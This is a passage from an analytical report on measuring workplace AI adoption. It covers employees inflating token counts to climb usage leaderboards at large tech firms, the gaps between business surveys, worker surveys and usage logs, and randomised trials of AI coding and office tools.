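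A first query shows very little experimentation, though, and use beyond the target is better evidence that people found the assistant worthwhile. Under the 100-query target, 25% of active employee-months had more than 110 queries, while 5% had more than 220 under the old 200-query target. Some of these people probably had enough real work for 130 or 150 queries a month, but the old target had hidden this by pushing them up to 200. Others may have kept aiming for 200 out of habit, since a small cluster of counts remained there.

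First use also rose briefly when branches introduced the lower target. The notices and meetings may have persuaded a few more people to try the assistant, or some people who had thought 200 queries weren't worth the trouble may have been willing to fake 100.

The logs can't show how much anyone learned, because they contain the questions but not what employees did with the answers. The company never dropped the quota during the study, so the only record of voluntary use is from March 2025, before most of the staff had tried the assistant.

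## Company case reports: token leaderboards and usage targets

Gong and colleagues could read every query the Chinese company's staff sent. The evidence about big technology companies that ranked staff by AI use, or set them targets, comes mostly from company memos and employees who talked to reporters. Many of these companies counted tokens instead of queries, and people in the industry soon called inflating the count "tokenmaxxing".

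### Meta's leaderboard

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built an internal leaderboard of colleagues' token use. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) says the leaderboard covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the leading users titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens, including 281 billion from the top user. The employee took it down two days after the story appeared. Meta said it had not asked for its removal. The company has a separate official dashboard for its software engineers.

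Meta's statement confirms that the leaderboard existed. The evidence about what the tokens achieved is much weaker. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a few unnamed people at Meta who said that colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little result. They also said that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that anyone could confirm this by opening their prompts.

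The totals do show that people typed very little of this text. Sixty trillion tokens among 85,000 staff is about 700 million each. OpenAI estimates that a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens, so the average employee would have had to type more than 20 million such prompts in a month to reach that total. The top user averaged over 100,000 tokens a second, day and night.

### Why tokens are a poor unit of adoption

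Most of the tokens probably came from agents, which are programs that let a model do a job in many steps, such as opening files and running tests. The model typically keeps no memory between steps, so the agent resends the whole conversation each time, and every resent token counts toward the total.

Suppose two programmers, Pia and Quinn, have to fix the same bug. Pia finds the faulty function herself, pastes it into a chat with the error message (3,000 tokens) and gets back a corrected version (1,000 tokens). Quinn tells an agent to find and fix the bug. It starts with C = 9,500 tokens of code and instructions, and takes n = 20 steps, each adding d = 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The total is

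nC + dn(n + 1)/2 = 190,000 + 210,000 = 400,000.

Both end up with the same fix, but Quinn has used a hundred times as many tokens.

| How the programmer fixes the bug | Tokens | Multiple of Pia's |
|---|---|---|
| Pia asks one question | 4,000 | 1 |
| Quinn runs one agent for 20 steps | 400,000 | 100 |
| The same agent, counting each piece of text once | 29,500 | 7 |
| The agent gets stuck and needs 40 steps | 1,200,000 | 300 |
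| Quinn starts five 20-step agents and keeps the best fix | 2,000,000 | 500 |

An agent that struggles with a task adds more to Quinn's count than one that succeeds quickly. The count also depends on how the dashboard treats caching, which stores processed text so the model can reuse it without processing it again. If the dashboard leaves out reused text, Quinn's count is about seven times Pia's instead of a hundred times. The count also varies by model, because models divide text into tokens differently and some write out long reasoning before a short answer.

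Token counts don't reliably show how much a company spends. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses, Meta's 60 trillion tokens would cost about $300 million. Gergely estimates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but thinks Meta's discounts could reduce that to somewhere above $100 million.

### Amazon's target and its change of guidance

*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon's target was for over 80% of its developers to use AI every week. A developer who already uses AI every week has no need to inflate their token use to meet that target. But Amazon also had a leaderboard, Kirorank, which scored staff on their activity on Kiro, its AI platform for developers.

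On 12 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon staff were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts. In the version Ars Technica ran, *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), the claim comes from employees describing what colleagues did. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* includes first-hand accounts from employees who admitted cheating to climb the leaderboard, one of them after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

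According to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it anyway. Employees who expect a penalty have a reason to pad their counts, even if the company would never impose one.

*Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon's Kirorank leaderboard closed in May. Amazon told staff that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. In a separate statement, the company described it as a beta dashboard that had never been a formal or approved tool. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI".

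*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo with new guidance for Amazon's engineers, published on 27 October. The memo calls measures such as token usage, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that using them as targets could raise costs. It says engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools should treat this as "a finding, not a failing" and explain why to their manager. If managers follow this advice, engineers have less reason to fake use, and a low count becomes more informative.

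But the same memo weakens the incentive to be honest. It says the metrics are appropriate to consider, with care, when engineers think about their careers. Tilo notes that it doesn't say whether the metrics are used in formal reviews or promotion decisions. An engineer who reads the whole memo would probably still avoid having the lowest count on the team.

Amazon says it keeps the metrics because they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". That may be true, and such a correlation would be useful because outcomes for customers can take years to appear. But if those outputs include the number of code changes, agents can raise both usage and the number of changes without improving the product. The correlation could also weaken once engineers know that managers rely on the metrics.

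The memo's practical advice is better. It tells managers to find out why teams at the 10th percentile of AI adoption aren't using it effectively, and whether those at the 90th are delivering more as a result. To answer either question, somebody has to look at the work. Amazon has also adopted a measure it calls normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. However, two months before the memo criticised counting lines of code, Amazon's head of human resources published *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (Galetti, 2026), whose headline achievement is 100,000 lines written with AI.

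### How staff raise their counts

A Microsoft engineer gave the most detailed admission, telling Gergely that they inflated their token use to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features nobody intended to develop, and gave it tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand. A classifier like the one Gong and colleagues used would probably label nearly all of this as work-related, because the topics are related to real work.

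At Salesforce, a business software company, a widget showed each engineer their own spending on AI and the minimum the company expected. When Gergely's report was written, the minimum was $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Some engineers had the tools build software unrelated to their jobs just to use up tokens. Engineers could also look up colleagues' spending on a web page, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If enough people do that, the average keeps rising even if nobody gets more done with the tools.

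By December, Salesforce was limiting AI use. *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* (Kervin, 2026) reports budgets of $100 to $1,000 a month, with larger requests needing a business case. A comparison of the company's token spending before and after the limits would reflect the change in rules as well as any change in how useful staff found AI.

These reports establish that padding happens and how people do it, but not how common it is. Employees at several companies describe similar tricks, and some admit to using them. However, the Microsoft and Salesforce accounts each rely on one engineer, and reporters have little reason to quote people who use the tools normally. The same article could be written about a company where 1% of staff pad their counts or one where half do. The Chinese company's figure of 31% repeated or off-task queries was measured, but it comes from one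 firm that threatened fines.

### Reviews, promotions and layoffs

Some employers have attached consequences to AI use more openly. The consulting firm Accenture told senior staff they would need to show "regular adoption" of AI tools to be promoted, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026). Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, which refers to results rather than usage. In November the Washington Post reported that some employers require staff to use a specific number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

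Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, describes an internet company in Shenzhen where programmers must have AI write more than 80% of their code or risk a worse quarterly rating. Programmers complained daily that the company's counter had recorded AI-written code as handwritten. The article also says that some employees have to pass off their own proposals as AI output to get them approved. In those cases a company would report AI use that never happened, and its logs would be more accurate than its managers' impressions.

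A low token count can also mean that someone was away. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had chosen people for layoffs using, among other things, token-usage dashboards, keystroke data and performance rankings. All 26 had taken protected leave, and they argue that people on leave cannot accumulate such scores. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) quotes Meta's reply that the claims "lack merit" and that people made the decisions, not AI.

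The allegation was still unproven that month. Huxiu's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a judge had refused to halt the layoffs and that the merits were awaiting arbitration. The article also cautions against treating the leaderboard that a Meta employee built as a tool for choosing whom to lay off. But even an unproven allegation gives staff who fear redundancy a reason to keep their counts up, especially if their employer won't say how it uses the figures.

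### Counts that rise without the user

Software companies can also raise usage figures, even if no employee pads them. For example, Microsoft decided to count people who view certain AI-generated meeting notes as active users, and GitHub credits programmers for automatic code reviews. Changes like these affect many people at once, so they should appear in daily data as a sudden jump on the date of the change. In an annual growth figure, they would look like more people choosing to use AI.

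Technology companies' staff could also make demand for AI look stronger than it is by padding their usage. Roytburg points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are heavily invested in the technology they press employees to use. The effect on sales is probably modest. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, put the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $70 billion in May 2026, and didn't think the big technology companies accounted for a disproportionate share. Even at list prices, Meta's tokens would have cost about 15% of that revenue, and some of them were surely used for real work.

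### The employers' case

Luria also gives the main argument for rewarding use, which is that people are "rigid in how they do things" and most won't try something new without an incentive. Managers can't list in advance every job a general-purpose assistant might help with, so they may need many employees to experiment and a way to find those who have discovered something. SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, likewise says the leaderboards began as an effort to encourage experimentation.

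Shopify, which makes software for online shops, started a token leaderboard in 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were doing, so anyone padding their count might have to explain it. Shopify later renamed the board a usage dashboard to discourage competition, and began cutting off access when someone's spending spiked within a day. This caught "runaway agents", which had been using tokens without anyone intending it. Thawar also found it more useful to look at who had the highest cost per token than at who spent the most overall, because expensive tokens tended to come from in-depth work.

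Gergely considers Shopify's leaderboard a success, but the evidence is mostly Thawar's own account. In September 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained that some workers were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. A token count includes the tokens used to produce this material but not the time colleagues spend reviewing it.

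Better evidence for compulsion comes from an online education company in China, where researchers tested an AI tool that helped sales staff match prospective students with teachers for trial classes. Staff had been underusing the tool, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. Professor Cao, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that a temporary period of compulsory use had unexpectedly led to sustained adoption. This supports the argument that people need a push to discover what a tool can do. But each use presumably involved a real prospective student, so staff had much less room to inflate their usage than they would under a token target.

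Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, is more pessimistic about mandates. A report he co-wrote found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to comply superficially. He recommends encouraging staff to experiment and share what worked, instead of requiring them to use a set number of tokens.

Companies have reported some large gains. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". This is Bosworth's own estimate for one exceptional person. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an Amazon team called Velocity Labs took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. A finished product is much better evidence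 of benefit than a token count, but it doesn't show that a usage target helped, because a small team with a clear goal might have used AI heavily without one.

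## Surveys compared with logs: hidden use, shallow use and disagreement over adoption rates

Surveys reach people whose employers keep no usage logs, and they give nobody a reason to send pointless queries. But adoption estimates from the main surveys of 2026 range from a quarter to nearly nine-tenths, mostly because the surveys count different things.

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports rates between 17% and 20% for December 2025 to early May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure as 25.0%.

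Two other surveys ask workers about their AI use. Gallup (2026), a polling company that also advises employers, surveys a random sample of US employees. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives a quarterly figure from an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64.

For *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, reports a survey of 1,032 US executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

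| Survey | What it asks | Whose answers, and how they count | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Any use of AI in a business function in the past two weeks | Businesses, roughly one vote each | Autumn 2026 | 25% |
| Gallup | How often people use AI at work | Employees | August 2026 | 53% a few times a year or more, 32% a few times a week or more, 16% daily |
| Bick and colleagues | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Employed adults | Second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% |
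| McKinsey | Regular use in at least one business function | Respondents, weighted by their country's share of world GDP | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| McKinsey | Any positive effect of AI on operating profit | The same respondents | May–June 2026 | 37% |
| Atlanta Fed, in Allen | Use of any of seven kinds of AI technology | Executives, weighted by their firms' headcount | November 2025 | 78% |

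### One vote per firm or one per worker

Different adoption rates can all be correct, as an invented example of ten firms shows. Nine have 10 employees each and one has 110. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI, so 20% of firms have adopted it. Those two firms employ 120 of the 200 workers, so 60% of workers have an employer that uses AI. If half of those 120 people use it themselves, the rate among workers is 30%.

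Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms but have 56.2% of the jobs, according to Allen, and they also have the highest AI adoption rate. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averaged the six Census surveys up to early October 2026 and found adoption rates of 40.7% for those large firms and between 21% and 28% for every size group below 100 employees.

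Allen thinks firm size and sampling explain a considerable share of the gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures, which were 18% and 78% at the end of 2025. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted Census answers from around the same time by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, so weighting alone closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap.

Differences between the two surveys' questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The Atlanta Fed lists seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, and counts a firm that uses any one of them as an adopter. The rate for text generation with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was 54%. An executive may also know about projects that the person completing a Census form doesn't know about, or may feel some pressure to report that the firm uses AI.

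### What counts as using AI

In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Almost all of the rise came from the change in wording, so treating the two series as one would wrongly suggest a surge in adoption.

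The St. Louis Fed economists had expected a larger jump. Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. They applied this pattern to the US production figure of 7% in early 2025 and estimated that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose. With the October 2025 figure of 10%, the same method gives 45.4%, well over twice what the new question found. They suggest that the European survey gets more yes answers because it names eight specific technologies. They also note that Census supplements with more detailed questions found higher rates, so some firms apparently don't think of what they do as AI until they see it listed.

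In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again. An executive order had renamed AI, so the form now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census results, shows 24.6% of firms answering yes just before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%. Successive surveys go to different groups of firms, and each group answers every 12 weeks, so it is fairer to compare a group with its own previous answer. The share answering yes rose by 2.4 points over 12 weeks in the first group to see the new name, and by 2.6 in the second. In the four groups before them, which saw the old name, it rose by between 2.1 and 3.2 points. The new name therefore seems to have made little difference to how many firms answered yes.

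The name may have confused other firms. Allen reports that about 10% to 11% of firms answered "do not know" in late 2025. The share was 13.9% after the change, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the name caused the increase. If all of that 13.9% were using AI, the national rate would be about 39% instead of 25%.

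Payment records avoid the problem of wording but have other problems. Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, put adoption at 46.6% in January in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), based on what businesses had paid for. Its figure had reached 55.9% by September. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but as Benaich points out, the sample is Ramp's customers. They may well be more willing than average to buy new software. Payment records also miss free tools, and a payment shows only that somebody bought a subscription. Ramp was right that the old Census question missed a lot of AI use, but the broader question still gave a rate well under half of Ramp's.

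### A few times a year, or every day

Gallup's 53% includes people who used a chatbot only a few times last year. The surveys' results are much closer for regular use. Allen reports that in November 2025, 40.7% of workers in the survey by Bick and colleagues used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. Daily users were therefore about 30% of all users, as they were in Gallup's August 2026 figures (16 out of 53), although Gallup asks about AI in general and the surveys were nine months apart. A third survey, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, found that 33% of workers who used generative AI in December 2025 did so daily.

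Surveys can also disagree about the direction of change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* shows work use falling in Hartley's recent results but rising towards 50% in the other two surveys.

### What people report and what logs record

In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues published a meta-analysis based on 106 results from studies that compared people's estimates of their own digital media use with logs. Self-reported use had a correlation of only 0.38 with logged use, so it accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in logged use. Some people overestimated their use and others underestimated it, and their estimates were rarely accurate.

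Most of that research concerned phones and social media, and some of the mismatch may come from incomplete logs, for instance when they cover only one of a person's devices. The research gives more reason to doubt the amounts people report than their yes-or-no answers. Most people can probably remember whether they use AI for their job, but they will find it much harder to estimate how many hours a week they spend on it or how much time it saves them. Software developers in one trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

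For AI at work, the nearest comparison covers tasks rather than time. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a national sample of workers which parts of their jobs they used generative AI for, and compared the results with measures that other researchers had built from chatbot logs. They concluded that the log-based measures assigned too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. This could happen when a nurse asks a chatbot to make an email to a patient's family kinder. The text may contain nothing to distinguish it from a salesperson's email, so a classifier would reasonably label it as writing correspondence. In a survey, the nurse could report that it was part of caring for a patient.

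Logs and surveys also weight people differently. Suppose one programmer has 500 conversations with an assistant in a month and nine teachers have one each. The programmer accounts for 98% of the conversations but only 10% of the users. A company deciding how much computing power to buy needs the share of conversations, while a government that wants to know which jobs AI is reaching needs the share of users.

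### Use that employers can't see

An employer's logs cover the tools it pays for. If someone pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account, the employer's dashboard shows nothing.

Gallup's results imply that some use happens outside official programmes. In August 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 49% said their organisation had introduced it. So at least 4% of employees use AI without reporting that their employer has introduced it. The true share is probably higher, because many of the 49% don't use AI at all. Some of these users may not know what their employer has bought.

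The gap is larger when business surveys are compared with worker surveys. Around the end of 2025, firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI accounted for 32% of employment, but about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Taken at face value, these figures imply that at least nine in every hundred workers were using it at firms that hadn't reported any use. But the worker survey also includes people the business survey leaves out, such as government staff, and the person answering for a firm may not count a colleague drafting an email with AI as the business using it. The St. Louis Fed economists think the earlier, much larger gap between the two kinds of survey came mostly from how they measured use, and the effect of the 2025 rewording supports this view.

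Allen also doubts that "shadow AI", meaning use without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT staff, still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report so much adoption themselves. This is a good argument about surveys, but shadow AI can still be missing from a firm's logs. If a firm has 1,000 Copilot licences and an employee prefers a personal ChatGPT account, the firm has adopted AI, but the employee appears on its dashboard as a non-user.

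The best-known figure for hidden use comes from a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in which 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. The survey predates much of the spread of company licences, and Microsoft sells such licences. *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, a more recent report from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, found that 38% of employed people who used AI on free accounts used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among those who paid for their own subscription and 76% among those with access through an employer. Work use is thus most common on accounts that employers can log, but it is also common on other accounts. Many employers are happy for staff to use a free chatbot, and the survey doesn't show how much of the use on these other accounts was forbidden.

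People may hide their use from surveys as well. In the Microsoft and LinkedIn survey, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Allen suggests the direction of this bias has changed. When chatbots were new and companies worried about leaks, staff and managers had reason to play down their use. Now senior leaders in particular may feel they should report some use. He says researchers still need to establish whether this pressure meaningfully affects the results.

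The same pressure could affect one of Gallup's findings. Employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week, and Gallup calls this support the strongest driver of adoption. Support may well encourage use, but frequent users may also notice their manager's support more, and people whose managers dislike AI may not report using it, even in a survey their employer will never see.

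Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a survey and a log that agree aren't necessarily accurate. Imagine a company of 100 people with a usage target:

| Group | People | In the company's log? | Answer to a staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the official tool for real work | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Send only filler to meet the target | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Use personal accounts for work and admit it | 10 | No | Yes |
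| Use personal accounts for work and hide it | 10 | No | No |
| Don't use AI | 40 | No | No |

Fifty people use AI for their work. The log shows 40 users, ten too few, because it misses 20 of the 50 and counts ten people who only send filler. The survey's total of 50 is correct, but it also counts those ten and misses ten people who do use AI for their work. A manager who used the survey to decide who needed training would pass over the ten who only send filler.

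### Most users spend little time with AI

ActivTrak sells software that monitors what employees do on their computers, so it can record how long they spend in many companies' AI tools instead of asking them. In its data, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working time in AI tools, which is under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week.

ActivTrak (2026) then sorted workers into stages of use, with data on 120,620 people at 1,009 organisations from late 2025 to mid-2026. Of all workers, 27% used AI as a research assistant, 14% used it for tasks such as drafting, and 2% had built it into several steps of their work. This last group grew by 36% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only from 1,739 people to 2,369. More than 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next.

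These large samples of logged behaviour are useful, but they come from a vendor that benefits if companies decide to monitor AI use more closely. Its customers have also chosen to monitor their staff, so they are not a random sample of employers. The figures depend heavily on definitions. The three stages add up to 43% of workers, but an earlier ActivTrak report, covered in HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak Study Finds AI Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It*, put the share of employees using AI tools at 80%. A worker who opens a chatbot once may count as a user without qualifying for any stage, and the two reports may cover different people.

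Surveys also suggest that use is shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the study by Bick and colleagues, reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Under 3% of individual tasks have at least half of the people who do them using AI for the task. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, whose estimates of their own AI use averaged 1.5 hours a week. That is nearly 4% of a 40-hour week, a much larger share than for most of ActivTrak's users. But executives aren't typical employees, and Parry's results are a reason to treat their estimates as rough.

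Young cites ActivTrak's figures as evidence that companies' AI projects disappoint because use is too shallow. The time figures don't establish this, because time in a tool is a poor measure of its value. Suppose Rosa spends two minutes a day getting spreadsheet formulas from an assistant, and would need half an hour to work them out herself. Sam spends 40 minutes a day getting the same assistant to write reports that he could have written himself in 40 minutes. Rosa's use looks shallow, at 0.4% of an eight-hour day against Sam's 8.3%, but she saves 28 minutes a day and he saves nothing.

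A better assistant could reduce the time people spend with it by answering correctly the first time. Time spent is even less informative for agents, because someone may spend a minute giving an agent a job that takes it three hours. Monitoring software that records which websites and applications people have open could also record the use of AI features in a word processor as ordinary word processing.

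ActivTrak found that people who spent 7% to 10% of their time in AI tools had the highest productivity score of any group, though only 3% of users fell in that range. This doesn't show that moving other people into the range would help, since those who use AI that much may have different jobs or may have been more productive already. ActivTrak's July report also describes productivity in "productive hours" a day, so someone who finishes a task an hour early could be credited with an hour less. ActivTrak's chief executive warned in Fortune (2026) against pushing everyone to the deepest level of use, where gains may stall and costs may exceed the benefits.

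Survey respondents report benefits from AI to their own work more often than to their organisation. In McKinsey's survey, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had any positive effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees at organisations with AI thought it had made them more productive, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

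These answers can all be honest. If 30% of a firm's staff each save an hour in a 40-hour week, the firm gains at most 0.75% of its working time, which few executives would notice in their accounts. Staff may also spend the hour on something that brings in no money, or be wrong about having saved it.

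## Productivity: randomised trials and estimates calculated from logs

People who report that AI saves them time have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid this guess by offering a tool to some people, or for some tasks, chosen at random, and comparing the results with the rest. The average difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone offered the tool, whether or not they used it. Researchers can calculate this effect without usage logs, which they need only to estimate what the tool did for the people who used it.

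### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

The best-known trial of AI coding tools randomised tasks instead of people. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of early 2025, but they didn't have to use AI.

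The researchers calculated the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. The 19% estimate adjusts for this using the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take.

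Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about how AI affected the time they took. The outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

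Counting lines of code would have been just as misleading as asking the developers. When developers could use AI, they produced 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, which would have looked like a large gain in productivity, although the jobs took longer. Screen recordings of 74 tasks showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

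AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't, and the slowdown didn't obviously shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. It was also similar for developers who reported using AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. But with only 16 people, the trial could easily have missed a real difference between light and heavy users. The main result is specific to experts working on mature code they know well, with tools that are now nearly two years old. Becker and colleagues expected that better tools could reverse it.

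### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the original developers, AI now reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

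METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people who valued AI most avoided the trial. More developers than before declined to do half their work without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred some too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

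A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the others, so the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of those five from the trial, AI speeds up only two of the remaining seven tasks, and the measured saving is 14%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't tell by how much. One outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an overall speed-up of 6% from METR's data, or about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. Its assumptions are chosen to favour a large effect, so the 20% figure is a test of how much selection could matter, not a best guess.

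Time was also hard to measure in the second trial. Some developers did something unrelated while an agent worked, and afterwards found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. A usage log would cover these heavy users, whom the trial was losing, but it would have no record of the same work done without AI.

### From an offer to an effect per user

Companies can avoid some of these problems by randomising who gets a licence. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three such trials of GitHub Copilot, run at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code as the programmer typed. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs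 from about 6% to 46%. The estimate is imprecise partly because most developers completed no pull requests in a typical week.

The 26% is an effect on users, not on everyone offered the tool. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect per user = effect of the offer ÷ increase in the share of users caused by the offer.

If offering people a tool raises average output by 10% and the share using it by 50 percentage points, the estimated effect per user is 20%. This estimate is right only if the offer had no effect on people who didn't take it up. It also depends on what counts as use in the log.

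Cui and colleagues counted a developer as an adopter from their first use of Copilot, even if they later stopped. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up. Two reminder emails the following February raised the figure to 42.5% within two weeks. If some of these people tried Copilot once and gave up, the effect on those who kept using it was probably larger than 26%.

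The trials recorded how many of Copilot's suggestions each developer accepted, but the 26% estimate doesn't distinguish daily users from one-off users, so it doesn't show whether heavier users gained more. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and were more productive with it. This is consistent with people using a tool more when it helps them more, but it could also mean that beginners had more to gain from any help.

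Becker and colleagues object to pull requests as a measure because AI might lead developers to split the same work into smaller pull requests. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. That was probably true when Copilot only completed lines of code, but the argument is less convincing for agents that can open a dozen pull requests in an afternoon. A company that rewards AI-written code would also give its staff a reason to split their pull requests.

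### Half the weeks, or a single click

The largest trial of office AI measured both use and results with Microsoft's own logs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months, with no requirement to use it for particular tasks.

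More than 90% of the workers with access tried Copilot at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks in the firm with the lowest use to 75% in the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted their use about twice as well as their use of email, meetings and documents before the trial did. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training or management explains much of the difference between firms. A high usage rate may therefore reflect training or management as much as the tool's usefulness.

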